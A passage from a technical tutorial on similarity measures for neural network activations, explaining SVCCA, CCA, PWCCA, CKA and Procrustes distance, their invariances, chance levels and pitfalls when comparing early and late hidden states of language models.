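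| 85% of variance | mean over directions kept | 1, 2 | 1.00 |
| 85% of variance | sum divided by original number of neurons | 1, 2 | 0.50 |

An 85% variance threshold removes u₂ from the early matrix, because u₁ alone accounts for 90% of the variance. It keeps both directions in the late matrix, because the first accounts for only 80%. The remaining early direction, u₁, lies inside the late subspace, so its correlation is 1.

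The name of a measure is not enough to reproduce a score. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) found that differences between implementations of CKA had a large effect on the score. For SVCCA, a report should state the truncation rule, whether it applies to variance or to singular values, and how the program combines the correlations.

### Which changes leave the score the same

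Plain CCA depends only on the subspaces that the centered columns span. If A is any invertible matrix, XA spans the same subspace as X. The orthonormal basis for XA is then Q_X B for some rotation or reflection B, and M becomes BᵀM, which has the same singular values. Centering also removes any constant added to a column. Plain CCA is therefore invariant to every invertible linear map of the neurons, with or without added constants, even if the map differs between the two matrices.

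SVCCA is invariant to fewer changes, because truncation depends on the sizes of the directions. These changes to either matrix never affect the score:

- adding a constant to any column
- multiplying the whole matrix by one nonzero number
- rotating or reflecting the neurons' axes, which includes reordering the neurons

In the last case, if R is the rotation or reflection, then XR = U_X S_X (V_XᵀR). U_X and S_X stay the same, so truncation keeps the same columns of U_X.

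Other invertible linear maps leave the score unchanged if truncation keeps the same subspace after the map as before it. Kornblith and colleagues state this condition, while Klabunde and colleagues simply list SVCCA as not invariant to such maps. Raghu and colleagues call the method invariant to affine transformations (linear maps plus constants) in their abstract, but this is strictly true only of its CCA step.

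Rescaling a single neuron can break the invariance. If the second early neuron in the example shrinks to a tenth of its size, X becomes (3u₁, 0.1u₂). The first direction now accounts for 9/9.01 of the variance, or 99.9%, so the variance rule drops u₂ and the score rises from 0.80 to 1. Plain CCA and SVCCA with the appendix rule both still give 0.80. Under the appendix rule, the first direction's share is only 3/3.1, or 97%, so both directions stay.

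Rescaling neurons changes SVCCA's results in real networks too. Raghu and colleagues noticed that batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron, slightly lowered the similarity between a layer and the one before it, because it changed which directions made up 99% of the variance. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten translation transformers from different random starts and tested how often a measure could match a part of one network to the corresponding part of another. Plain CCA succeeded 85.3% of the time both before and after the step that rescales each neuron, while SVCCA succeeded 78.2% of the time before it and 83.0% after.

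Normalisation in a language model usually also divides each hidden state by its overall size. The divisor differs from problem to problem, so the division is not a linear map of the neurons and can change even the plain CCA score. Early and late states should therefore both come from before normalisation or both from after it.

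## Finding the chance level

Two unrelated activation matrices can get an SVCCA score well above zero by chance. For example, two matrices of pure noise with 1,000 rows score about 0.48 if they keep 300 directions each, and about 0.19 if they keep 50. This happens because CCA chooses weighted sums of columns that match, and with more columns to combine, it finds better matches by luck. A raw score therefore means little without the chance level for matrices of the same sizes.

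### When the score stops depending on the data

In the extreme case, luck explains everything. Kornblith and colleagues proved this for every similarity measure that, like plain CCA, ignores invertible linear maps of the neurons. Let X and Y be two activation matrices with *n* rows and *p* columns, and suppose that the rows of each are linearly independent, which requires at least as many neurons as examples. Then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for any third matrix Z. The proof takes four steps:

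1. Add *p* − *n* rows to X so that it becomes a square, invertible matrix X′. This is always possible because the existing rows are independent. Extend Y to Y′ in the same way.
2. Let A = X′⁻¹Y′. A is invertible because both of its factors are.
3. Then X′A = Y′, and the first *n* rows of this equation are XA = Y.
4. The measure ignores invertible maps, so s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

A researcher could replace the early states with random numbers and get the same score. This is because each neuron is a list of *n* numbers, and *n* independent lists span every possible list of that length, so any layer with *n* independent neurons spans the same subspace.

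Centering lowers the limit to *n* − 1, because centered lists must sum to zero. Once either matrix spans all the centered lists, the other lies within its span and every canonical correlation is 1. Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states have 4,096 numbers, so plain CCA will normally return a perfect score for any comparison on 4,097 problems or fewer.

SVCCA isn't fully invariant to linear maps, and truncation usually brings the number of directions below the limit. But chance affects the score even when the number of directions is well below the limit.

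### The expected score of unrelated matrices

Suppose that the two matrices keep p₁ and p₂ directions, where p₁ is the smaller number. To make them unrelated, put the rows of one in random order. The average score over all such orders follows from the correlation between a single pair of directions:

1. Let *q* be an early direction and *w* a late one, both centered and of length 1. Their correlation is the dot product *q*·*w*.
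2. When *q* is in random order, the expected value of qᵢ² is 1/n. The expected value of qᵢqⱼ for two different positions is −1/(n(n − 1)), because the entries of *q* sum to zero.
3. Multiply out (*q*·*w*)². The squared terms contribute 1/n. The cross terms contribute 1/(n(n − 1)), because the products wᵢwⱼ for different positions sum to −1. The total is 1/(n − 1).
4. The matrix M, whose singular values are the canonical correlations, contains p₁ × p₂ such dot products. The squares of its entries add up to the same total as the squares of its singular values, so the squared canonical correlations have an expected sum of p₁p₂/(n − 1).
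5. Divide by p₁, the number of canonical correlations:

expected mean squared correlation = p₂/(n − 1)

With 1,000 problems and 300 directions in each matrix, the chance level is 300/999, or 0.30. This result doesn't require normally distributed activations. It is a special case of a formula for the RV coefficient in *Tests of independence and Beyond* (Josse and Holmes, 2013). The RV coefficient is the same as linear CKA on centered data.

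SVCCA averages the correlations without squaring them, so its chance level is higher. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2024), in *Canonical Correlation Analysis*, review the theory of correlations between large independent datasets, whose squares follow a curve called the Wachter distribution. If both matrices keep *p* directions, and c = p/(n − 1) is at most one half, the curve gives

expected SVCCA score ≈ (sin θ − θ cos θ)/(πc), where cos θ = 1 − 2c,

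and the highest correlation is about sin θ. For unrelated matrices with 1,000 rows:

| Directions kept in each | Mean squared correlation | SVCCA score | Highest correlation | Correlations that must equal 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 300 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0 |
| 600 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 1 | 201 |

The last row contains perfect correlations because two 600-dimensional subspaces of a 999-dimensional space must share at least 600 + 600 − 999 = 201 directions, whatever the data. *Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support* (2016) points out that such correlations carry no information about the true ones. A tutorial, *Finding the needle in high-dimensional haystack* (2018), advises having more observations than the larger set has variables. That is necessary but not enough, since the last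 row meets this condition, with 1,000 problems and 600 directions, and still contains perfect correlations.

The chance level of the mean squared correlation depends on the matrix that keeps more directions. If the early states keep 100 directions and the late states keep 600, the chance level is 0.60, the same as if both kept 600. A higher score from one cut to the next may therefore mean only that the later states spread over more directions. With 300 directions, noise would give a mean of about 0.9 if only the top five correlations were averaged.

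Using more problems lowers the chance level, but slowly. When the number of directions *p* is small compared with the number of problems *n*, the expected SVCCA score is about 0.85 × √(p/(n − 1)), so halving it takes four times as many problems. With 300 directions, lowering it to 0.1 takes about 22,000 problems.

Some scores are well above chance. In the digit tutorial, the plain CCA mean is 0.41, compared with a chance level of about 0.19, and the SVCCA score is 0.73, compared with a chance level of about 0.04.

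Subtracting the chance level from a score doesn't recover the true similarity, because sampling also inflates real correlations. *High-Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2023) shows that the largest correlation in a sample overestimates the true one when the number of variables is large relative to the sample size.

### Shuffling the rows

A researcher can also measure the chance level directly, with the same software and settings that produced the score:

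1. Compute the score for the correctly paired matrices.
2. Put the rows of the late matrix in random order and leave the early matrix alone.
3. Compute the score again, with the same truncation rule and the same kind of average.
4. Repeat the second and third steps at least 200 times.
5. Count the shuffled scores that are as high as the real one or higher. Add 1 to this count, then divide by the number of shuffles plus 1. The result is the p-value.

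Shuffling changes only how the rows of the two matrices are paired. It also takes fairly little compute for SVCCA, since reordering the rows doesn't change the singular values. The program can reorder the directions it has already kept and recompute only the small matrix M.

The rows must be interchangeable, or the test gives false alarms. If a matrix has 300 tokens from each of 50 chains, shuffling individual tokens removes the similarity between neighbouring tokens and makes the chance level too low. If the chains are equally long, the researcher can shuffle whole chains instead.

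Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, turn this test into a calibrated score. They sort the real and shuffled scores together and take the value τ at the 95% mark. Then

calibrated score = (score − τ)/(1 − τ),

or zero if the score is below τ. A perfect match still gets 1. For 1,000 problems and 300 directions, τ would be only slightly above 0.48, because the average of 300 correlations varies little between shuffles. A raw score of 0.70 would then become about 0.42.

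Comparing every early layer with every late one and reporting the highest score inflates the score further, so the chance level has to come from the same search. Gröger and colleagues apply one shuffle to all the layers of a model, find the highest score, and repeat. In their simulations with unrelated data, calibrating each pair of layers separately still left the maximum too high.

They used the method to re-examine a claim by Huh and colleagues (2024) that as neural networks become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way. The test used 1,024 image-text pairs and 204 pairings of a language model with a vision model. The correlation between the language model's capability and the linear CKA between the two models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. For an unbiased version of CKA, it fell from 0.65 to −0.01. SVCCA, which they tried on a smaller set of models,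 also lost its upward trend.

Agreement about which examples are neighbours remained after calibration, but agreement about the exact distances between close neighbours did not. For each example, Gröger and colleagues found the 10 nearest examples in each model and counted how many were the same. This overlap still rose with capability after calibration, with a correlation of 0.84 compared with 0.85 before. Its chance level is 10/1,023, or about 1%, and doesn't depend on the width of the model.

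All 204 pairings were significantly more similar than chance on both CKA and neighbour overlap, but calibration removed much of the evidence that larger models were *more* related. A small p-value for early and late states is similarly weak evidence, because it only rules out that the states are completely unrelated, which nobody expects of two states of one model working on one problem.

In one set of simulations, the chance level of SVCCA hardly changed with the width of the model, unlike that of CKA. But those simulations kept a fixed number of SVCCA directions. Under the 99% rule, wider layers may keep more directions, which would raise the chance level.

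### Similarity inherited from the inputs

The shuffled score estimates the similarity that arises when nothing connects the rows, but it doesn't account for similarity that both states inherit from the question, such as its topic in a mixed set of problems. Shuffling pairs states from different topics, which lowers the shuffled score and makes the real score look high by comparison, even if the states share only the topic.

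Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, show how large this effect can be. They added so much random noise to the weights of an image network that the results were effectively random networks. On 20 images, the first layers of two such networks had a CKA of 0.99. The original network and a version with further training on similar images scored only 0.95. (With so few images, ordinary chance probably accounts for some of the 0.99 as well.)

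Their correction works on tables of similarities between examples. Let K be the table for one layer, with one entry for each pair of images, and let K⁰ be the same table for the raw images. A regression finds the multiple α of K⁰ that best fits K, and the method keeps the remainder:

dK = K − αK⁰

The program repeats this step for the other layer, adjusts the remainders slightly to make them valid inputs for CKA, and then computes CKA from them. The two trained networks then scored higher than the two random ones (0.72 versus 0.43), as one would expect.

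The correction also helped with text. Cui and colleagues trained copies of a language model further on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian, and compared each copy with the original. A copy should stay closer to the original if its new data resemble English. The rank correlation between data similarity and model similarity was −0.36 with ordinary CKA and 0.92 with the corrected version. The correction helped much less in a test of whether similar image networks have similar accuracy on corrupted images, raising the rank correlation only from 0.139 to 0.145.

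The method assumes that the inputs' contribution is additive, which is less plausible in deep layers. Cui and colleagues tried removing the previous layer's similarities instead of the raw input's. This helped in deep layers, but it also discarded what all the earlier layers had contributed, which is part of what a comparison of early and late states is meant to study.

SVCCA doesn't use tables of similarities, so it needs a different correction. One option is to regress every column of both matrices on a few features of the question, such as the leading directions of the hidden state at its last token, and run SVCCA on the residuals. With *k* such features, the chance level rises to p₂/(n − 1 − k), because the residuals have fewer dimensions. The correction removes only what the features predict linearly. A lower score afterwards may mean that the early and late states both contain information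 about the question. That similarity is real, but it shouldn't count as evidence about the reasoning in between.

Networks inherit similarity from their inputs only if the inputs have some structure. When Gröger and colleagues fed the same random numbers to two unrelated random networks, calibrated CKA stayed at zero, probably because random numbers contain no groups like topics or kinds of image.

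An untrained network provides another baseline. The researcher gives a model of the same design random weights, runs the trained model's chains of reasoning through it, since it can't write sensible ones itself, and computes the same early–late score. Any similarity comes from the text and the architecture. This baseline matters for transformers because the residual stream carries each token's vector forward whether or not the layers have learned anything. Kornblith and colleagues made a comparison of this kind for image networks. Networks trained on two different sets of images had similar early layers. These networks were much less similar to untrained ones, so the resemblance was not just a product of the architecture.

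The kind of random network used for comparison can determine the result. Cui and colleagues compared a network trained on one image collection with 50 networks trained on another, and counted how many of the 50 pairs were more similar than random networks were to each other. In the third block of layers, all 50 pairs met this criterion under ordinary CKA when the random networks had shuffled weights, but none did when the random networks had noisy weights. Researchers should therefore report how they made the weights random.

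### A case with 24 rows

*Under the Shadow of Babel* is a useful test because its matrices are so small. The researchers gave a language model with 24 layers short causal chains, such as a toaster heating, bread toasting and an aroma spreading. Some sentences started with the cause and others with the final effect, in English or Chinese. For each type of sentence, a matrix of 24 rows and three columns records how much attention each layer paid to the cause, the intermediate effect and the final effect. The paper reports these scores without a chance level:

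| Comparison | SVCCA score |
|---|---|
| English and Chinese, cause first | 0.73 |
| English, cause first and effect first | 0.64 |
| Chinese, cause first and effect first | 0.46 |

If SVCCA kept all three directions, the expected mean squared correlation for unrelated matrices is 3/23, or 0.13. The corresponding SVCCA score is about 0.31. All three reported scores are higher, though the lowest is not higher by much.

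But this calculation treats the rows as interchangeable, even though attention tends to change gradually from one layer to the next. Two unrelated smooth curves often correlate strongly. If the 24 layers amounted to only eight independent rows, the expected mean squared correlation would be 3/7, or 0.43, and the expected score nearly 0.6. A score of 0.46 would then be below chance, and 0.64 barely above it. We don't know the true number of independent rows, so we can't use the formula to determine whether the two lower scores are above chance.

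Shuffling the layers would have the same flaw, because it destroys the smoothness. Shifting one matrix relative to the other, with the last layers wrapping round to the start, would preserve most of it. But only 23 shifts are possible, so the p-value could never be lower than 1/24, or about 0.04. A better baseline would use the paper's data on attention to 13 parts of each sentence. The researchers could compute SVCCA between sets of three parts with different roles, such as the causes and effects in one set and the connecting words in the other. Those matrices would be just as smooth and come from the same model, so they would show how much similarity to expect between any two attention profiles.

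The paper also argues that the scores track how well the model reasons. The model's accuracy was about 91% on cause-first sentences in both languages, 88.5% on effect-first English and about 77% on effect-first Chinese, which is the same order as the scores. However, three numbers would fall into a given order by chance one time in six. The gap between 0.73 and 0.64 is also small, since each score is an average of three correlations and a drop of 0.27 in one of them would produce it.

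## SVCCA against CKA and other measures

Even when a score is well above chance, its size depends on the measure. For the two small matrices in the earlier example, X = (3u₁, u₂) and Y = (2u₁, 0.6u₂ + 0.8u₃), the score is 0.80 with SVCCA, 0.90 with projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), and about 0.97 with centered kernel alignment (CKA). The measures differ in how much weight they give to high-variance directions and in what changes to the neurons leave their scores the same.

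### Four alternatives

PWCCA keeps the canonical correlations and changes only how they are averaged. Morcos and colleagues introduced it because they doubted that all canonical directions matter equally. When they compared networks during training with the finished versions, many correlations were still changing long after performance had levelled off. Directions that settled early stayed stable, and the rest kept drifting, so they were probably noise. PWCCA gives more weight to directions that account for more of the activations. If hᵢ is the *i*-th canonical direction on the early side, with length 1, and xⱼ is the *j*-th early neuron, then

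PWCCA = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ, where αᵢ = Σⱼ |hᵢ·xⱼ|.

In the example, the early canonical directions are u₁ and u₂, with weights 3 and 1, so the score is (3 × 1 + 1 × 0.6)/4 = 0.90. If the late neurons supply the weights, the weights are 2 and 1, and the score is 0.87. Anyone reporting a PWCCA score therefore has to say which matrix supplied the weights. Applying an invertible linear map to the other matrix doesn't change the score, but stretching the matrix that supplies the weights can change it. PWCCA also omits SVCCA's truncation step, as *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) points out, so it normally gives 1 when there are fewer problems than neurons.

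Linear CKA starts from the rows instead of the columns. For each matrix, it takes the dot product of every pair of centered hidden states. This gives two tables, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, that show which problems the model represents as similar. CKA is the cosine between the two tables when each is read as one long list:

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The second form gives the same number from neuron-by-neuron tables, which are smaller when there are more problems than neurons. In the example, YᵀX has 6 and 0.6 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so CKA is 36.36/(√82 × √17) = 0.97. Rotations and overall scaling don't change CKA, but stretching one direction more than another does. Other versions replace the dot product with a different similarity function, such as the RBF kernel, which depends on the distance between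 two states. Kornblith and colleagues found that this made little difference in most of their experiments.

Procrustes distance measures how far apart the matrices remain after the best possible rotation or reflection R. Each matrix is first centered and divided by its norm. Then

d² = min ‖Y − XR‖² = 2 − 2‖XᵀY‖∗,

where ‖·‖∗ is the sum of the singular values. The distance d² runs from 0 to 2, and in the example it is 2 − 2 × 6.6/√50 = 0.13. Subtracting half of it from 1 gives a similarity of 0.93. Like CKA, it ignores rotations and overall scale and responds to uneven stretching.

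Cosine similarity is the simplest of the four. It compares the two hidden states of each problem directly,

cos(xᵢ, yᵢ) = xᵢ·yᵢ / (‖xᵢ‖ ‖yᵢ‖),

and averages over problems, which gives 0.94 here. It ignores only the length of each state. If the two late neurons trade places, the average falls from 0.94 to exactly 0, while the other measures stay the same. Cosine similarity therefore makes sense only if each position in the vector means the same thing in both states, as it roughly does at two points of one residual stream. It is of little use between networks. Morcos and colleagues found with PWCCA that image networks trained on correct labels resembled one another more than networks that had memorised random labels. Cosine and Euclidean distance did not reveal this difference.

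Cosine similarity is also sensitive to constant offsets. Adding 10 to the first neuron's value in every row of both matrices would raise the average cosine above 0.99, even if the rows did not match. Subtracting each column's mean first prevents this.

### CKA as weighted CCA

Kornblith and colleagues explain the gap between SVCCA and CKA by writing both in terms of the directions from the singular value decomposition. Let uᵢ and vⱼ be the early and late directions, and let λᵢ and μⱼ be their squared singular values, which are proportional to variance. Then

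mean squared CCA correlation = Σᵢⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / p₁

linear CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / (√Σλᵢ² × √Σμⱼ²),

where p₁ is the number of directions in the smaller matrix. CKA adds up the same squared dot products as CCA, but multiplies each by the variance of both directions. The early variances in the example are 9 and 1, and the late ones are 4 and 1. The perfectly matched first pair therefore gets a weight of 36 and the second pair a weight of 1. The corresponding weights are 6 to 1 for Procrustes, 3 to 1 for PWCCA and 1 to 1 for SVCCA.

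The effect is clearer if the second pair has nothing in common, so that Y = (2u₁, u₃):

| Measure | Original example | Second pair unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| SVCCA | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| PWCCA, early weights | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Procrustes similarity, 1 − d²/2 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Mean cosine | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Linear CKA | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Half of the late subspace is now new, but CKA falls by only 0.01. Hidden states in language models often have a few directions with very high variance, so a high CKA between early and late states may reflect only those directions.

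CKA does better than SVCCA and PWCCA when one subspace lies inside the other, a case in which those two measures give 1. If the early state has 50 equally variable directions and the late state has the same 50 plus 150 new ones of equal variance, CKA and Procrustes similarity give 50/(√50 × √200) = 0.5. Linear regression also shows which state contains the other, because the late state predicts all of the early state's variance but the early state predicts only a quarter of the late state's.

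### Should a measure ignore linear maps?

Raghu and colleagues wanted a measure that ignores invertible linear maps because the next layer can undo them. If an invertible matrix A transforms the activations X into XA, changing the next layer's weights from W to A⁻¹W gives the original result, since (XA)(A⁻¹W) = XW.

Kornblith and colleagues reply that such a measure fails when there are more neurons than examples (see the previous section). They also argue that the relative scale of directions matters in practice. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions with the highest variance, so stretching a layer's activations changes what the next layer learns from them, especially if training stops early. Distances between examples also depend mostly on these high-variance directions, and they carry useful information. Image-generation methods, for example, use distances inside a network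 to judge whether two pictures look alike. Networks with different random starts also tend to develop similar high-variance directions. A measure that ignores all linear maps would give the same score to two networks that match only in their highest-variance directions as to two that match only in their lowest. For these reasons, Kornblith and colleagues want a measure to ignore only rotations and overall scale.

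The right measure for comparing early and late states depends on the claim. If the claim is that one is a linear re-expression of the other, the measure should ignore linear maps. Removability, however, depends on the later layers, whose weights are fixed. If those layers read a result from one direction at one scale, they may be unable to use a version that is rotated or a hundred times smaller. CKA and Procrustes respond to changes in relative scale, but like SVCCA they ignore rotations, and neither accounts for what the later layers read.

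Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, show how far CKA can diverge from linear alignment. Their paper is about comparing artificial networks with brains, but the proof applies to any two layers. Take two features that are uncorrelated and equally variable. One layer has *M* neurons that carry the first feature and one that carries the second, and the other layer has the reverse. If each group of copies shares its feature's outgoing weight, the next layer receives exactly the same input from both. A linear map also turns either layer exactly into the other. Yet

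CKA = 2M/(M² + 1),

which is 0.80 for two copies, 0.20 for ten, and approaches zero as *M* grows. SVCCA gives a perfect 1 up to 98 copies. At 99, the rarer feature accounts for only 1% of the variance in each layer, so the usual threshold removes it. One layer then keeps only the first feature and the other only the second, and the score drops to 0.

Yamins and Nayebi prove that if linear CKA is close enough to 1, a rotation and one overall rescaling bring the two sets of activations close together, so linear regression between them also fits well. Under regularity conditions, the share of variance that the regression leaves unexplained is at most a constant times (1 − CKA). Without those conditions, the bound is much weaker because it uses the square root of (1 − CKA). The constant depends on the matrices, so a CKA of 0.9 doesn't guarantee any particular quality of fit.

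One proposed correction to CKA counts each distinct feature once, however many neurons carry it. It requires individual neurons to correspond to features. The theory behind it predicts such neurons inside a transformer's feed-forward parts but not in the residual stream, so it isn't clear how to apply the correction to hidden states.

### Tests with known answers

Kornblith and colleagues based their best-known test on an assumption about what should be similar. They trained ten image networks with the same design and different random starts. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer of another, which should be the one at the same depth. These are the shares of correct matches:

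| Measure | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| SVCCA, mean of squares | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| SVCCA, mean | 9.9% |

SVCCA failed to match the right layers at every truncation threshold tested. This is strong evidence against using SVCCA to match layers across image networks, but weaker evidence against using it for language models, because SVCCA matched layers correctly about 80% of the time in the translation transformers described earlier.

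In a simulation by Morcos and colleagues, their own measure, PWCCA, did best. They generated two artificial sets of activations that shared some directions and otherwise contained unrelated noise, and varied the ratio of shared directions to noise. As the share of noise rose, the plain CCA average fell well below the true similarity, PWCCA stayed nearly constant, and SVCCA was in between. But weighting directions by size can help only if the shared directions account for more of the activations than the noise does, and in a real model a small direction may carry the answer.

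Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, 2021) tested similarity measures against what the activations can be used for. They deleted directions from the last layer of the language model BERT, starting with those of lowest variance, and compared what was left with the original. They counted a change as detectable once the distance exceeded the usual distance between two BERT models trained from different random starts. They also trained a probe to predict a sentence's sentiment from the remaining directions. With all directions kept, the probe was 80% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

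| Measure | Share of directions deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA changed only after most of the readable information about sentiment was gone. This matters for redundancy claims because the late state could gain or lose much readable information while CKA stayed high.

Part of PWCCA's advantage is surprising, because its threshold was also high. It rated the seventh layer of one BERT model as less similar to the seventh layer of another than to any other layer of its own model. Ding and colleagues suggest that random initialization mostly affects small, unimportant directions, that layers of the same network pass these directions on to one another, and that CCA gives them too much weight. If so, CCA-based scores between early and late states of one model will tend to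 be high partly because the residual stream carries unimportant directions forward.

They then collected large sets of activations and asked whether greater distance from the best-performing one went with a greater difference in performance. The table shows some of the rank correlations:

| What varied | Performance measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and random start | Sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
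| Deleted directions and random start | Sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random start of fine-tuning | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Random starts of pretraining and fine-tuning | Accuracy on sentences with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Random starts of pretraining and fine-tuning | Accuracy on sentences with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes was first or close to first in most rows. All three measures did poorly in the last two rows, so similar activations did not guarantee similar behaviour on unusual inputs. In their survey, Klabunde and colleagues describe a separate experiment that deleted neurons from image networks, where Procrustes and CKA tracked the change in behaviour better than CCA measures did.

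The broadest comparison is by Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *ReSi*, a benchmark with 24 measures, 14 network designs and seven datasets. Two of its six tests ask whether similarity scores track differences in models' accuracy or individual predictions. Three ask whether a measure can separate groups of models trained in different ways, such as with correct or random labels. The last one is the closest to a comparison of early and late states, since it checks whether similarity falls as two layers of one network get further apart. These are the results for the measures discussed here:

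| Measure | Overall rank, language | Overall rank, vision | Layer test, BERT | Layer test, image network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 1 | 8 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Procrustes | 7 | 6 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| SVCCA | 8 | 22 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| PWCCA | 17 | 16 | 1.00 | 0.11 |

(The layer scores are rank correlations, and 1 means that similarity always fell with distance.)

PWCCA ordered BERT's layers perfectly despite ranking low overall. This fits the results from Ding and colleagues, since differences between random starts can't affect comparisons within one model. SVCCA did much worse on the same layers. Both measures use canonical correlations, so the likely causes are that SVCCA weights them equally and that its truncation can keep a different number of directions in each layer. This is a good reason to report PWCCA or CKA alongside SVCCA in a series of early and late comparisons.

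On BERT, SVCCA tracked differences in models' predictions about as well as CKA, with correlations of 0.47 and 0.48. The benchmark paper recommends CKA or distance correlation, a related measure, for language models, but no measure did well on every test. All the models were classifiers, so the benchmark doesn't show how well the measures perform on written reasoning.

### Faults of CKA

CKA can change drastically without any change in what a network does. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, prove this for a simple case. Copy a centered activation matrix, leave a fraction *r* of the rows in place, and move all the others a distance *c* in one direction. As *c* grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

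r/(1 − r) × ‖mean of the unmoved rows‖² / (mean of ‖x‖²) × √D,

where D = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ² is the effective number of dimensions. If the next layer's weights are at right angles to the movement, its output doesn't change at all.

In the special case of a single outlier, *r* is 1/n, because after centering, moving one row is equivalent to moving all the others the opposite way. With 10,000 problems, an outlier whose original state had average length, and 100 effective dimensions, the limit is about 0.0001 × 1 × 10 = 0.001, so CKA would be almost zero even though 9,999 of the 10,000 hidden states are identical. SVCCA would fail too, because truncation keeps only one direction when the outlier accounts for 99% of the variance.

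Outliers can also raise the CKA score. If the same few problems have extreme states early and late, they dominate both tables of similarities. Davari and colleagues cite a case in very wide and deep image networks, where large blocks of later layers had a high CKA with one another. Later work traced the similarity to a few images with shared characteristics. Recomputing CKA without the largest-norm rows is an easy way to check for this.

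Davari and colleagues also manipulated CKA directly. They took a trained image network with an accuracy of 85.9% and trained it further to produce chosen CKA values between its layers while keeping its outputs the same. Accuracy was 85.4% when they made the first and last layers highly similar, 85.5% when they made all the layers similar, and 85.4% when they made them all dissimilar. They also made the chart of CKA values between layers look like a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot. In the version with uniformly similar layers, the network had moved some images of one class far away from all the rest, much as in the theorem. The experiment shows that a high CKA between an early and a late layer is compatible with essentially the same performance as a low one. It doesn't show that most published values are misleading, because ordinary training doesn't aim for particular CKA values.

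High CKA doesn't imply equally useful features either. The same researchers compared an image network trained on correct labels with one trained on random labels and an untrained one. CKA between their early layers was fairly high, but their filters were very different, and probes showed that their features weren't equally useful. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) cautions that high CKA between two layers shows similar geometry but doesn't show that the second layer leaves its input unchanged. It still takes high similarity among late layers as evidence that they refine the features very little. The BERT results make this inference doubtful, because refinement in low-variance directions would hardly affect CKA.

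With few examples, standard CKA is also biased upwards. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for unrelated random matrices with *n* rows and p₁ and p₂ columns, which simplifies to

CKA ≈ √( p₁p₂ / ((p₁ + n + 1)(p₂ + n + 1)) ).

For two independent random matrices with 4,096 columns each, the width of Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states, the expected standard CKA is 0.80 for 1,000 problems, 0.29 for 10,000 and 0.04 for 100,000. Real hidden states have fewer effective dimensions than random matrices, so the bias is usually smaller, but it can still be large. Murphy and colleagues compared image networks with recordings of brain activity and found that shuffling the brain data barely lowered standard CKA.

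Most of the bias comes from the diagonals of K and L, which contain the similarity of each example with itself. These entries are large in any two matrices, related or not. The correction sets the diagonals to zero, which gives K̃ and L̃, and replaces the product ⟨K, L⟩ with an unbiased estimate:

[ tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(1ᵀK̃L̃1)/(n − 2) ] / (n(n − 3))

Here 1 is a column of ones, so 1ᵀK̃1 is the sum of all the entries in K̃. The same formula replaces both terms in the denominator of CKA. Murphy and colleagues found that this version stayed at zero for random and shuffled data. It can be slightly negative, which is normal for an unbiased estimate of zero. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) uses the unbiased estimate to compute CKA in small batches when the full activations don't fit in memory.

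Removing the bias doesn't remove random error. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA between image models became stable at about 10,000 images. CKA with a narrow RBF kernel, which depends mostly on close neighbours, needed 30,000.

### Choosing a measure

The table below includes regression, which should be fitted on one set of problems and scored on another, because a regression on thousands of neurons can fit noise.

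| Question | Measure | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Can a linear map turn the early state into the late one? | Linear regression of late on early | Run it in the other direction too |
| Do the two states share directions, whatever their variance? | SVCCA | Report the chance level and the number of directions kept in each matrix |
| Do they share the directions that make up most of the activations? | PWCCA | Use many more problems than neurons, and say which state supplied the weights |
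| Are the same problems similar to each other in both states? | Debiased linear CKA | Repeat it without outliers and without the largest directions |
| Is the late state a rotated copy of the early one? | Procrustes distance | Center and normalise both matrices first |
| Has the vector in the residual stream changed direction? | Cosine similarity | Subtract column means first |
| Is the answer easier to read from the late state? | None of these; train probes on both states | Use the same kind of probe and the same training problems |
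| Does the answer survive without the layer or reasoning step? | None of these; delete it and run the model | Test on problems that need the step |

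## What a high score between early and late states implies by itself

A high score between early and late states isn't enough to show that the later computation is redundant. That conclusion usually rests on three inferences: the states share linear information, the early state therefore already contains the answer, and the later computation is therefore unnecessary. Each inference needs evidence that the score doesn't provide.

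### From a high score to shared information

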